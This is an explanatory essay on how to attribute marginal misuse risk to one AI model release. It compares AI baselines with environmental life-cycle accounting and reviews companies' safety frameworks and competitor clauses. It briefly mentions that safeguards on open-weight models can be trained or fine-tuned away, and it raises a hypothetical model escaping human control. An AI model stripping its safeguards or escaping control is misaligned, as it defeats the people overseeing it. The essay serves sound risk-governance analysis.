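# Attributing marginal risk to a single AI model release

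## Model releases, marginal risk and two kinds of accounting

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the organisation use it. Developers differ in how much control they keep afterwards. Some run the model on their own computers and answer requests from customers. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the weights and run a copy. Some people who gain access may use the model to do harm, for example to write scams, break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon.

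Marginal risk is the harm that a single model release adds to what would have happened without it. Researchers and developers use the idea when they argue over whether to publish a model's weights, because a model that gives attackers nothing new seems to do little damage, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation. They disagree about what "without it" should mean. Environmental engineers have had a similar disagreement since the early 1990s over how much pollution to attribute to a single product, and the methods they developed help clarify the arguments about AI.

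### What a release is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges releases on a spectrum from closed to open. At the closed end, outsiders cannot interact with the model, as with Google's Flamingo. Next is hosted access, where people can use the model only through a particular application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. An application programming interface (API) lets customers' own software send requests to the model, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it a little more on their own examples, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights and, in the fullest case, the training code and data.

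For most models that people call "open source", developers publish the weights but keep the code and data private, so "open-weight" describes these models better. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them.

A developer can also move along the spectrum over time. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, mention staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, and deprecation, in which it narrows access. Narrowing access is possible only until the weights are released because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one.

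A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit how many requests they send, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards and, as a last resort, shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can train the safeguards away, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that uses other software, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Websites that distribute the weights can stop further downloads if the developer asks, but users can keep sharing existing copies from one computer to another, as Kapoor and colleagues note.

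Monitoring fails for much the same reason, though less completely. A developer can't observe how someone uses a model on a private machine. But companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models they run, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers might arrange some monitoring with them. Security fixes are also less effective for open-weight models, because they protect only those who choose to install them, whereas the developer of a hosted model can correct a flaw for everybody at once.

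The contrast between open and closed models has limits. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can sometimes weaken its safeguards too, and API providers see little of what happens to a model's answers after delivering them. Having a model's weights is also not enough to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also requires computing power, technical skill and a usable tool. The largest open-weight models need a great deal of hardware to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Far more people can download such a model than can run or fine-tune it, at least until hardware gets cheaper or somebody else offers to run it for them.

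A company that hosts its model can begin with a rough forecast of harm and correct course when abuse appears, but one that publishes weights has to make a single forecast before release that covers every future use of every copy. OpenAI could not usefully intervene after releasing its own open-weight models, so in its study of them, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to technology that people already had.

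### Marginal risk and its baselines

Differential harm is one version of marginal risk. In general form, for a chosen period:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under a stated baseline without it

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts the same as ten certain deaths. The difference can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model, or from all models together, with nothing subtracted.

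The main difficulty with that definition is the word "stated", because different sources state different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. This definition allows more than one baseline, since a closed chatbot and a search engine offer an attacker different things. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses as its baseline a world in which attackers do not use language models. It draws the baseline figures from historical attack rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and defines marginal risk as the risk added by the use of language models. OpenAI compared its models with others already available, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

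These choices can matter more than any measurement, because two people can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether a release is dangerous. In an invented example, forecasters expect 2 units of harm a year in a world with nothing newer than 2023-level models, and 9 if one new model is added to that world. In today's world, where misusers already have several comparable models, they expect 10 units without the release and 12 with it. The marginal risk is then 7 against a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and 2 against a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The absolute risk of all models and older tools together is 12.

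A baseline should also describe what would have happened over the same period if the developer had withheld the model, not what happened before the release. If fraud rises by a tenth in the year after a release, the release may have caused all of the rise or none of it, since fraud might have been growing anyway. Nobody can observe this baseline, so assessors have to estimate it, whether they work before the release or after it.

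### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects, from extracting the raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Consultants, companies and public authorities have used it for over three decades, and two international standards, ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, govern it. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) calls on AI researchers to adopt the method and describes its four stages. The assessor sets the goal and scope, takes an inventory of what flows in and out (fuel, water, emissions), converts those flows into effects such as global warming, and interprets the result.

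In life cycle assessment, the functional unit is the amount of service against which all effects are measured. For transport, it might be one kilometre travelled by a vehicle, a passenger or a tonne of freight. A crowded bus does badly per vehicle-kilometre but well per passenger-kilometre, so the choice of unit can decide which product looks cleaner. The system boundary determines which processes count. An assessment of a car might include the steelworks but exclude the steelworkers' meals.

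Allocation means dividing a shared burden. A combined heat-and-power plant burns fuel to produce both electricity and heat, so an assessor has to decide how much of the pollution to assign to each. According to Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, assessors usually divide it in proportion to a property the products share, such as energy content or price. If a steel mill sells its waste heat, the assessor can use only price, because steel and heat have little else in common.

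Substitution avoids dividing the plant's emissions between heat and electricity. The assessor assigns all of them to the heat, then subtracts the emissions avoided at other power stations, which run less because the plant's electricity replaces theirs. The result can be negative if those stations are polluting enough. In the argument about AI, a substitute is another model or tool that would serve the same misuser for the same purpose, and much will depend on how good the available substitutes are.

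### Two questions about the same kilowatt-hour

Allocation belongs to attributional life-cycle assessment, which estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product. Substitution belongs to consequential life-cycle assessment, which estimates how those burdens change because people make and use the product. Weidema's *Market information in life cycle assessment* (2003) illustrates the difference with two circles, each representing all the world's environmental exchanges. In one, the assessor cuts out the slice that belongs to an activity such as driving. In the other, the assessor looks at how the total changes when somebody adds or removes that activity. Weidema also phrased the attributional question as "Who shall we blame for the way things are?" Either method can look backwards or forwards in time.

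An example with invented numbers shows how far the two kinds of accounting can diverge. A grid delivers 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year. Half comes from dams and reactors that emit almost no CO2, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the average is 200 grams. The dams and reactors already run at full output, so gas plants meet any new demand. A new factory uses 1 GWh a year. The attributional assessor multiplies the factory's use by the grid average and assigns it 200 tonnes of CO2. The consequential assessor multiplies it by the gas plants' rate and finds that the factory causes 400 tonnes.

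Both are right, and the new average accounts for the missing 200 tonnes. The grid emitted 20,000 tonnes before the factory opened and emits 20,400 now, which raises the average to about 202 grams. At that average, the factory's share is 202 tonnes. The other 198 tonnes of the increase are assigned to the older customers, even though none of them has done anything differently.

The consequential figure has the opposite defect, which is that the shares don't sum to total emissions. If every customer on the grid took responsibility for 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, because each could be the one whose demand keeps the gas plant running, the accounts would add up to 40,400 tonnes, nearly twice what the power stations emit. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burritt and Christ, 2019) treats this as a basic limit of the consequential method. A government that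 wants to stay within a carbon budget needs shares that sum to the total. The paper's example also shows why buying a clean product may not reduce emissions. If the cleanest supplier already sells all it can make, a new customer displaces an existing one, who then buys from the dirtier supplier that still has spare capacity.

Which plant responds to new demand depends on the time frame. In the short term, existing plants run harder. In the long term, the grid company may build a wind farm to serve the factory, which could bring the factory's true effect close to zero, or postpone closing an old coal plant, which could raise it well above 400 grams. Ekvall thinks the long-term effects usually matter more for the environment, since a power station lasts for decades. But estimates from models of the Nordic electricity system vary widely with the modeller's assumptions about fuel prices and policy.

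### When each method is proper

Assessors have argued over how to use the two methods for about as long as the methods have existed. Some hold that the only purpose of an assessment is to inform decisions, and that only the consequential method does so. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, argued more narrowly that analysts often mislead policymakers by presenting attributional results as if a policy based on them would deliver the benefits they imply, when the results don't estimate what the policy would change. American support for corn ethanol became a standard example of this problem.

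Critics replied that economic models may predict the wider changes badly, and that attributional figures still work well for product labels and for checking whether companies comply with a regulation. Plevin and colleagues agreed that the predictions are uncertain, but argued that the uncertainty is useful to decision-makers because it gives them a reason to choose options that turn out well under every plausible assumption. They also accepted that the attributional method can be used to assign responsibility for harm.

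Even that concession was disputed. Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018), in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, argued that responsibility concerns consequences. In their view, a responsible decision-maker must answer for whatever the decision changes, and may choose to answer for the rest of the supply chain. Brander and colleagues objected that some responsibilities come with a role, as a parent's do, and exist before any particular decision. They also thought the consequential test was too demanding as a starting point, since a company would have to consider every action open to it, including those it never thought of.

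They illustrate their compromise with a food company that buys fish caught by bottom trawling, which damages the seabed. An attributional account makes the company responsible for the damage and lets it set a target, which it could meet immediately by switching to farmed fish. A consequential check then shows that other firms would buy the wild fish instead and the trawling would continue as before, so the company does better to help the trawler's owner adopt gentler gear. Weidema's group replied in *Social responsibility is always consequential* (2019) that none of this affected their central conclusion.

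Researchers have not settled which method to use. *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD Handbook* (Ekvall, Azapagic and colleagues, 2016) found that a leading European handbook contradicts itself on the choice. *Relevance of attributional and consequential information for environmental product labelling* (Weidema, Simas and colleagues, 2020) reported that the literature generally favours consequential labels for products, although every existing scheme is attributional. *Attributional & consequential life cycle assessment* (Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues) found no general consensus even on what the two methods represent.

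Plevin and colleagues' argument seems hard to escape for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because a share of blame does not estimate what the release would change. But Ekvall describes weaknesses in the consequential method that should temper confidence in its answer. Further work on a consequential study may add a causal link that reverses its conclusion, whereas further work on an attributional study brings it closer to a fixed result. Consequential results also depend more on who carries out the study, which makes the method easier to abuse. A developer assessing its own release, for example, could choose a convenient baseline. Ekvall would present the results only as foreseeable consequences within a chosen framework.

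Gillenwater (2025), who prefers "allocational" to "attributional", also warns in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* against combining the two methods in a single figure. Allocational accounting tracks emissions against an earlier year, while consequential accounting compares two scenarios for the same year, so their sum does not measure emissions that actually entered the atmosphere. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, for instance by subtracting the harm that a release causes from a company's share of the harm that all models do.

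### From electricity to model releases

Life-cycle studies of AI cover energy, carbon and water, and they face the same allocation problem. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) notes that if every company that builds on an open-weight model reports the full emissions from training it, those emissions are counted thousands of times, and if no company reports them, they are not counted at all. Applying the method to misuse is an analogy, not an established practice among assessors. The main choices carry over roughly as follows.

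| Choice | In the electricity example | For a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour | Expected harm per year, for one kind of threat |
| Baseline | The same grid without the factory | The same period without the release, with or without other modern models |
| Boundary | Every power station whose output changes | The released model alone, or also derivative models, defenders and rival developers |
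| Shared burdens | Average emissions, or the plant that responds | A share of total harm, or the harm that the release adds |
| Time horizon | Existing plants, or plants not yet built | Until a comparable model appears, or for as long as copies survive |

The unit needs more care than the table suggests, because a kilowatt-hour from one plant does the same work as a kilowatt-hour from another, while models can replace each other only for particular tasks. Two models may write equally persuasive scam messages while only one can guide a beginner through laboratory work. The other model can then replace it for fraud but not for biology. An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to take one threat at a time. Combining the estimates into a single figure requires deciding how to weigh different harms, such as stolen bank accounts and deaths, against each other.

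The two methods draw the boundary differently. Consequential accounting includes everything the decision changes and excludes everything else, however closely related it seems. In Gillenwater's example, a building replaces its oil boiler with a heat pump, and the superintendent's drive to work is excluded because it is the same either way. By that rule, an attack that would have happened identically with another model is excluded, even if the attacker used the released one. Attributional accounting sets the boundary by an agreed rule, such as "all harm done with this model or its derivatives", which would include the same attack.

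The time horizon can change a result as much as the baseline does. The invented release adds 2 units of harm a year against a post-AI baseline. If a rival would have published an equally capable model six months later, and misusers would have switched to it easily, the release adds about 1 unit in total. If nobody else would have published one for five years, it adds about 10. Before publishing, the developer has to guess which case applies, which depends on other companies' plans.

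The word "marginal" can mislead here. In economics and life-cycle assessment, it usually refers to a change small enough that its effect is proportional to its size. Ekvall uses "incremental" for changes too large for that, such as the arrival of a national fleet of electric cars. Suppose the gas plants on the invented grid can supply only 20 GWh more, and an old coal plant emitting 900 grams of CO2 per kWh covers anything beyond that. A new load of 30 GWh would cause 17,000 tonnes of CO2, but the marginal figure of 400 grams per kWh would give an estimate of only 12,000.

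A release is a change of the larger kind, because a developer either publishes a set of weights or does not, and cannot publish a thousandth of them as a test. The marginal risk of a release is therefore the whole difference between the world with it and the world without it, and a small-scale trial does not give a rate that can be multiplied up to estimate it. The risk that two releases add together also may not equal the sum of what each would add alone. In the earlier example, the same model added 7 units to a world without competitors and 2 to a world with several.

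The rival positions on how to judge a release differ mainly in what baseline risk, if any, they subtract from the risk with the model released. One camp would compare each model with what is available today, and Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework for doing so. Others would use a world without modern AI as the baseline, so that a developer cannot excuse its model by comparing it with one released last month. Those who would judge a release by its absolute risk would subtract nothing. An attributional approach would divide the total risk among everyone who contributed to it, perhaps by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

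These camps disagree about whether someone intent on misuse who could not get one model would have used another, and whether harm from a version that other people fine-tuned should be attributed to the original release. It is also unclear how a better score on a test of dangerous knowledge translates into expected harm, or how defenders and competing developers react once the weights are public. A long series of releases, each adding very little risk, may still end at a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

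## The view that a release should be compared with what is available today

People who favour comparing a release with what is available today judge a decision by what it changes. A developer cannot undo earlier releases, so if a scammer can already get convincing phishing emails from three free models, withholding a fourth that writes them equally well changes very little. In the terms of life-cycle assessment, this approach is consequential accounting with a post-AI baseline.

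Withholding a model also means losing its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with speeding up science, letting firms adapt a model to sensitive data without sharing it, and making it easier for small companies to compete. A developer that withholds a model equivalent to one already available gives up such benefits and, on this view, protects nobody. The same reasoning applies to safeguards on hosted models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is mostly critical, but even it finds it intuitively reasonable for a company to scale back its safeguards when a similarly capable model lacks them.

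Comparison is also easier than measuring absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on how often AI will cause them, but an assessor can give two models the same tasks and see which does better. Looking at one model alone can mislead. Kapoor and colleagues mention research in which open language models gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and point out that the same information is on the internet. They also cite two studies from early 2024, which found that a language model did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet. The models in those studies are now out of date, but a new study would still need a comparison group.

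Other industries make similar comparisons, but usually to keep safety standards from falling. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, forbids a new system to be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biosecurity research is a closer precedent, because one more laboratory working on a virus that several already handle may add little risk. But those laboratories work under much stricter regulation than AI developers do.

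The argument holds only if the misuser knows about the alternative and can easily switch to it. It also applies only to misuse. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms the people who use it, so another with the same fault harms more people, however many similar chatbots already exist.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in 2024. They borrowed from threat modelling, in which computer-security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. The assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time. For spear-phishing, in which a scammer tailors a message to its victim, the six steps would run roughly as follows:

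1. Identify the threat: who would send the messages, with what resources, and how a model would help. A lone criminal and a state agency work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Scammers were tailoring emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A filter that catches phishing emails written by people may catch AI-written ones as well, in which case the model adds little.
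5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The baseline in the fourth step may be hypothetical, such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API version would be safe, so the assessor has to find out how well its safeguards work.

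They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The studies of spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies did not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also thought the gaps explained why the debate had been so heated, since researchers had been analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Nearly three years later, in November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with the alternatives.

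### Two cases with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other software for flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing defences. Defenders used similar tools, paid outsiders to report flaws, and layered their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything. Language models also helped defenders, for example by extending the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had managed to automate the search with open models. Closed models were not clearly safer either, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from an engineer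 who wants to fix it.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable for fake intimate imagery. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made this easier because someone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and pass it on to others who needed no skill to use it. Their guardrails were also easy to get around, and several incidents had already caused clear harm. Because many of these models run on a phone or laptop, Kapoor and colleagues saw little hope of stopping their spread. They thought it more practical to act against the specialised versions and the websites that distribute the images.

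The imagery case also shows how much a model's marginal risk depends on when it is released. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones had robust safeguards. On this view, most of the marginal risk came with the early releases, which nobody can take back, and the next image model of similar quality adds little because abusers already have what they need.

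The finding on vulnerability detection is now out of date. It assumed, as Kapoor and colleagues stated, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still stated that the company's most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) had cited tests in which AI agents made progress on multi-step operations in a 32-step attack against a practice corporate network. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, cited dual-use risks when it let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights.

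Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that progress on a practice network does not translate directly into success against real companies. But a fuzzer cannot even attempt such an attack, so comparing a current model with a fuzzer no longer suggests a low marginal risk, though comparing it with other current models still might. In 2024 both comparisons suggested a low marginal risk for this threat, but now the result may depend on which one an assessor chooses.

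Kapoor and colleagues name three limits of their framework. It has no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits or to account for the downsides of not releasing a model, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release one. It covers known kinds of misuse but not dangers that nobody has thought of. It can help identify where developers need to coordinate with others, such as the social media platforms where fake images circulate, but it doesn't make them do so.

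### From open models in general to a single model

Governments took up the idea quickly. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department, which the president had ordered to report on open models, examined their marginal risks and recommended monitoring the models but not restricting them for now. In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* recorded a consensus in favour of assessing the risks of openness in marginal terms.

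Much of this discussion was about open models as a group. In the second and third steps of the 2024 framework, the assessor describes the risks and defences that would exist without any open models. If two open models are equivalent, neither can be used to justify releasing the other, because the baseline excludes both. A company deciding on its own release uses a different baseline, in which every competitor's model stays available, and this allows it to justify its release by pointing to someone else's.

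Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code only partly accepts comparing a release with what is already available. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6, on security, as permitting comparison with open models. That seems sensible for protecting weights from theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download for free. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may also relax its other safeguards by pointing to a competitor.

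The Code's safety chapter contains a provision on "similarly safe or safer models". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section with that title in a template for company safety frameworks drawn mainly from the chapter. Under the provision, a company can do less work on a new model if it shows that the model resembles one whose risks have already proved acceptable. Unlike a competitor clause, the provision does not let a company do less because a more dangerous model exists elsewhere.

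### What the company clauses allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which explain how AI companies will handle severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Since that survey, Google DeepMind has published a newer *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft a newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and Meta replaced its original test in April 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company said in May 2026 that it remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon's wording below comes from its February 2025 framework.

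| Company and version | What it compares the model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor's model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards | The safeguards that OpenAI requires of itself |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Other publicly available models and their safeguards | Whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, and how closely to guard the weights |
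| Microsoft, February 2026 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The model's risk rating |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must meet four conditions:

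- It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards.
- It judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

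The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) quoted a shorter version, in which OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full conditions are much stricter than that version, but they don't cover every case. Before each deployment, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models among other factors. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore affect an ordinary deployment decision without any public announcement.

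Google DeepMind attaches fewer conditions. It reasons that if other companies' public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from its own deployment "is likely low". It does not promise to announce such a judgement or to keep its safeguards stronger than those companies' safeguards. It lists other companies' models as a consideration for deployment safeguards against misuse, but not for those against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. This distinction is useful because a criminal who has one capable model may not need another, whereas two misaligned models give two chances for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues illustrate the same point with a hypothetical case in which one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a second could double that chance.

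Microsoft makes the comparison earlier, considering a model's "marginal capability uplift" when it decides whether to rate the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating leads to further review and stronger safeguards, so a model that only matches a freely downloadable one could receive a lower rating and avoid those requirements. Amazon also built the comparison into its thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which depend on whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond what is already public. It did not make clear whether that includes other AI models, in which case the thresholds would rise as competitors release more capable ones.

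OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid that problem by using two baselines. OpenAI defines its threshold for biological risk against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. Each company then considers competitors' models only when deciding how to respond to a model that has crossed a threshold. This way, the company still records the danger even when it decides that stronger safeguards would achieve little.

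All these comparisons require a company to know what its competitors' models can do and how well protected they are. Even its own models can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep some safeguards secret, exaggerate their models' abilities or use tests whose results others cannot compare. Any of these could lead a competitor to relax its own safeguards by mistake.

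Open-weight models are much easier to check, because anyone can download one, test it and see how quickly its safeguards can be removed. A competitor clause is therefore easiest to apply when the competitor has published its weights. OpenAI's promise to remain "more protective" is also easiest to keep in that case, since almost any safeguard on a hosted model protects better than one that users can remove.

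### A test that several equivalent models can all escape

Meta's original framework, published in February 2025, went further than the others by placing a model at the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta explained as one that "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, because the question is whether the harm would have happened but for one party's action.

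The test fails when several models can do the same thing. In a hypothetical example, three companies are about to release equally capable models. An attacker needs one of these models to carry out an attack, and any of the three would work. The expected harm is 10 units a year if at least one model is available, and zero otherwise. Each company assumes that the other two will release their models. If the first company withheld its model, the attacker would use the second or third and the expected harm would still be 10 units, so the first model adds nothing. The same is true of the other two. None of the three uniquely enables the attack, and none reaches the critical threshold, although together they account for all 10 units.

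Each company in the example has judged its own marginal risk correctly, given what the others do. The problem is using that figure as a threshold for danger, because a marginal risk of zero then means that no company has to act. Releasing the models one after another does not help much, because the first company to publish could still argue that an equivalent model will arrive within weeks and the attack would happen anyway, only slightly later.

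Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. They suggest that an AI company that dropped a safeguard because its competitors had none might face similar liability.

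Meta has since largely abandoned the test. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, the main question is whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in it. All three models in the example would qualify. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical threshold, for risks that Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment, but the glossary no longer includes the sentence about "this particular model". Meta was still applying the new framework when it published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* in July 2026.

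Since the change, more models can reach the high and critical thresholds, but the consequences are milder. Meta's instruction for a high-risk model used to be "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations", provided the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. At the critical level, "Stop" has become "Develop with Mitigations".

Meta has also left its baseline somewhat unclear. Its cyberattack scenarios describe what would cost much more or take much longer without frontier AI. But its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, lets the control group use existing AI models. If the control group uses models as good as Meta's new one, the study will show no uplift, even if all these models make an attack far easier than it would be without AI. Meta would then have to decide which comparison to use.

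### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.AI and at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, use marginal risk for a more modest purpose. Under their framework of November 2026, it helps determine how closely to examine an open-weight model before release. They compare the model with the "closed-source frontier", the most capable models whose weights remain private:

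- A model that exceeds the closed frontier warrants the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model at about the same level warrants standard evaluation procedures and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below that level warrants only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

The release decision depends on a separate risk classification. Developers can publish the weights of "green" models. For "yellow" models, they should restrict access or widen it in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. They should suspend the release of "red" models, which cross a fixed limit on dangerous outcomes, until they have re-evaluated them. So a developer can't publish a model that crosses such a limit merely because a closed competitor is more capable. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test what an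 attacker could make a model do by modifying its weights, as OpenAI did before publishing its open-weight models.

The tiers save effort on models that are unlikely to add much danger, but distance from the closed frontier is a poor measure of marginal risk. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best closed model gets 90 on a test of dangerous skills, the best open-weight model gets 60, and a developer is about to release an open-weight model that gets 75. The new model may be far enough below the frontier to qualify for the lightest scrutiny. If the closed model's safeguards hold, the release improves the best tool available to a misuser from 60 to 75. If the safeguards are easy to get around, the misuser could already use the model that gets 90, and the release adds little. The right level of scrutiny therefore depends on how well other companies protect their closed models, which the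 open-weight developer does not control and may not be able to find out.

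## The view that the baseline should be a world without modern AI

A developer that uses a fixed baseline estimates how much more harm people could do with its model than with the tools of some earlier date, such as 2023, or with no modern AI at all. The developer does not need to know how well other companies protect their models, and the estimate stays the same if a competitor releases a dangerous one.

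Stability is the main reason people favour a fixed baseline. Williams and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for all of them. If it drops its safeguards, every other company's marginal risk falls, and those companies can then drop their safeguards too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, raises the same worry in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

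The problem gets worse if companies also include competitors' unreleased models in the baseline. Suppose two companies each expect the other to publish an equivalent model within three months. Each concludes that its own release will bring the danger forward by three months at most, and both publish. Each forecast comes true partly because the other company made the same forecast. A baseline without modern AI leaves out both models, so neither company can justify its release by pointing to the other's.

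A fixed baseline also makes results from different years comparable. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task with 2023 tools, and three successive models raise it to 15%, 20% and 25%. Each model adds five percentage points over its predecessor, so the latest looks no more dangerous than the first, even though it adds fifteen points over 2023 tools.

Finally, a fixed baseline can show how much harm AI has added in total, provided the assessor counts all models together. In the earlier invented example, expected harm rises from 2 units a year in the 2023-level world to 12 in today's world with the new release. Newer AI therefore adds 10 units, compared with the 7 that the new model would add by itself. An experiment that compares people using one model with people using none measures something closer to the 7 than to the 10.

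*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much risk AI as a whole, rather than a single model, adds to several kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against small companies. It first estimates the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, then the risk if every attacker in the scenario used AI fully, and calls the difference marginal risk. No single developer could prevent that entire increase by withholding a model.

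### Chen and Alaga on naming the baseline

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Michael Chen and Jide Alaga (2025) examined what happens when developers leave the choice of baseline unclear. (Williams and colleagues cite it under another title, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*) Their pre-AI baseline can include some AI, since their example is a world with only 2023-level technology, which already included capable chatbots. Their post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

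Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Without a stated baseline, a claim that a model poses "low marginal risk" is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model adds little to what people could do in 2023, which would be reassuring, or that it is about as dangerous as several others already on the market.

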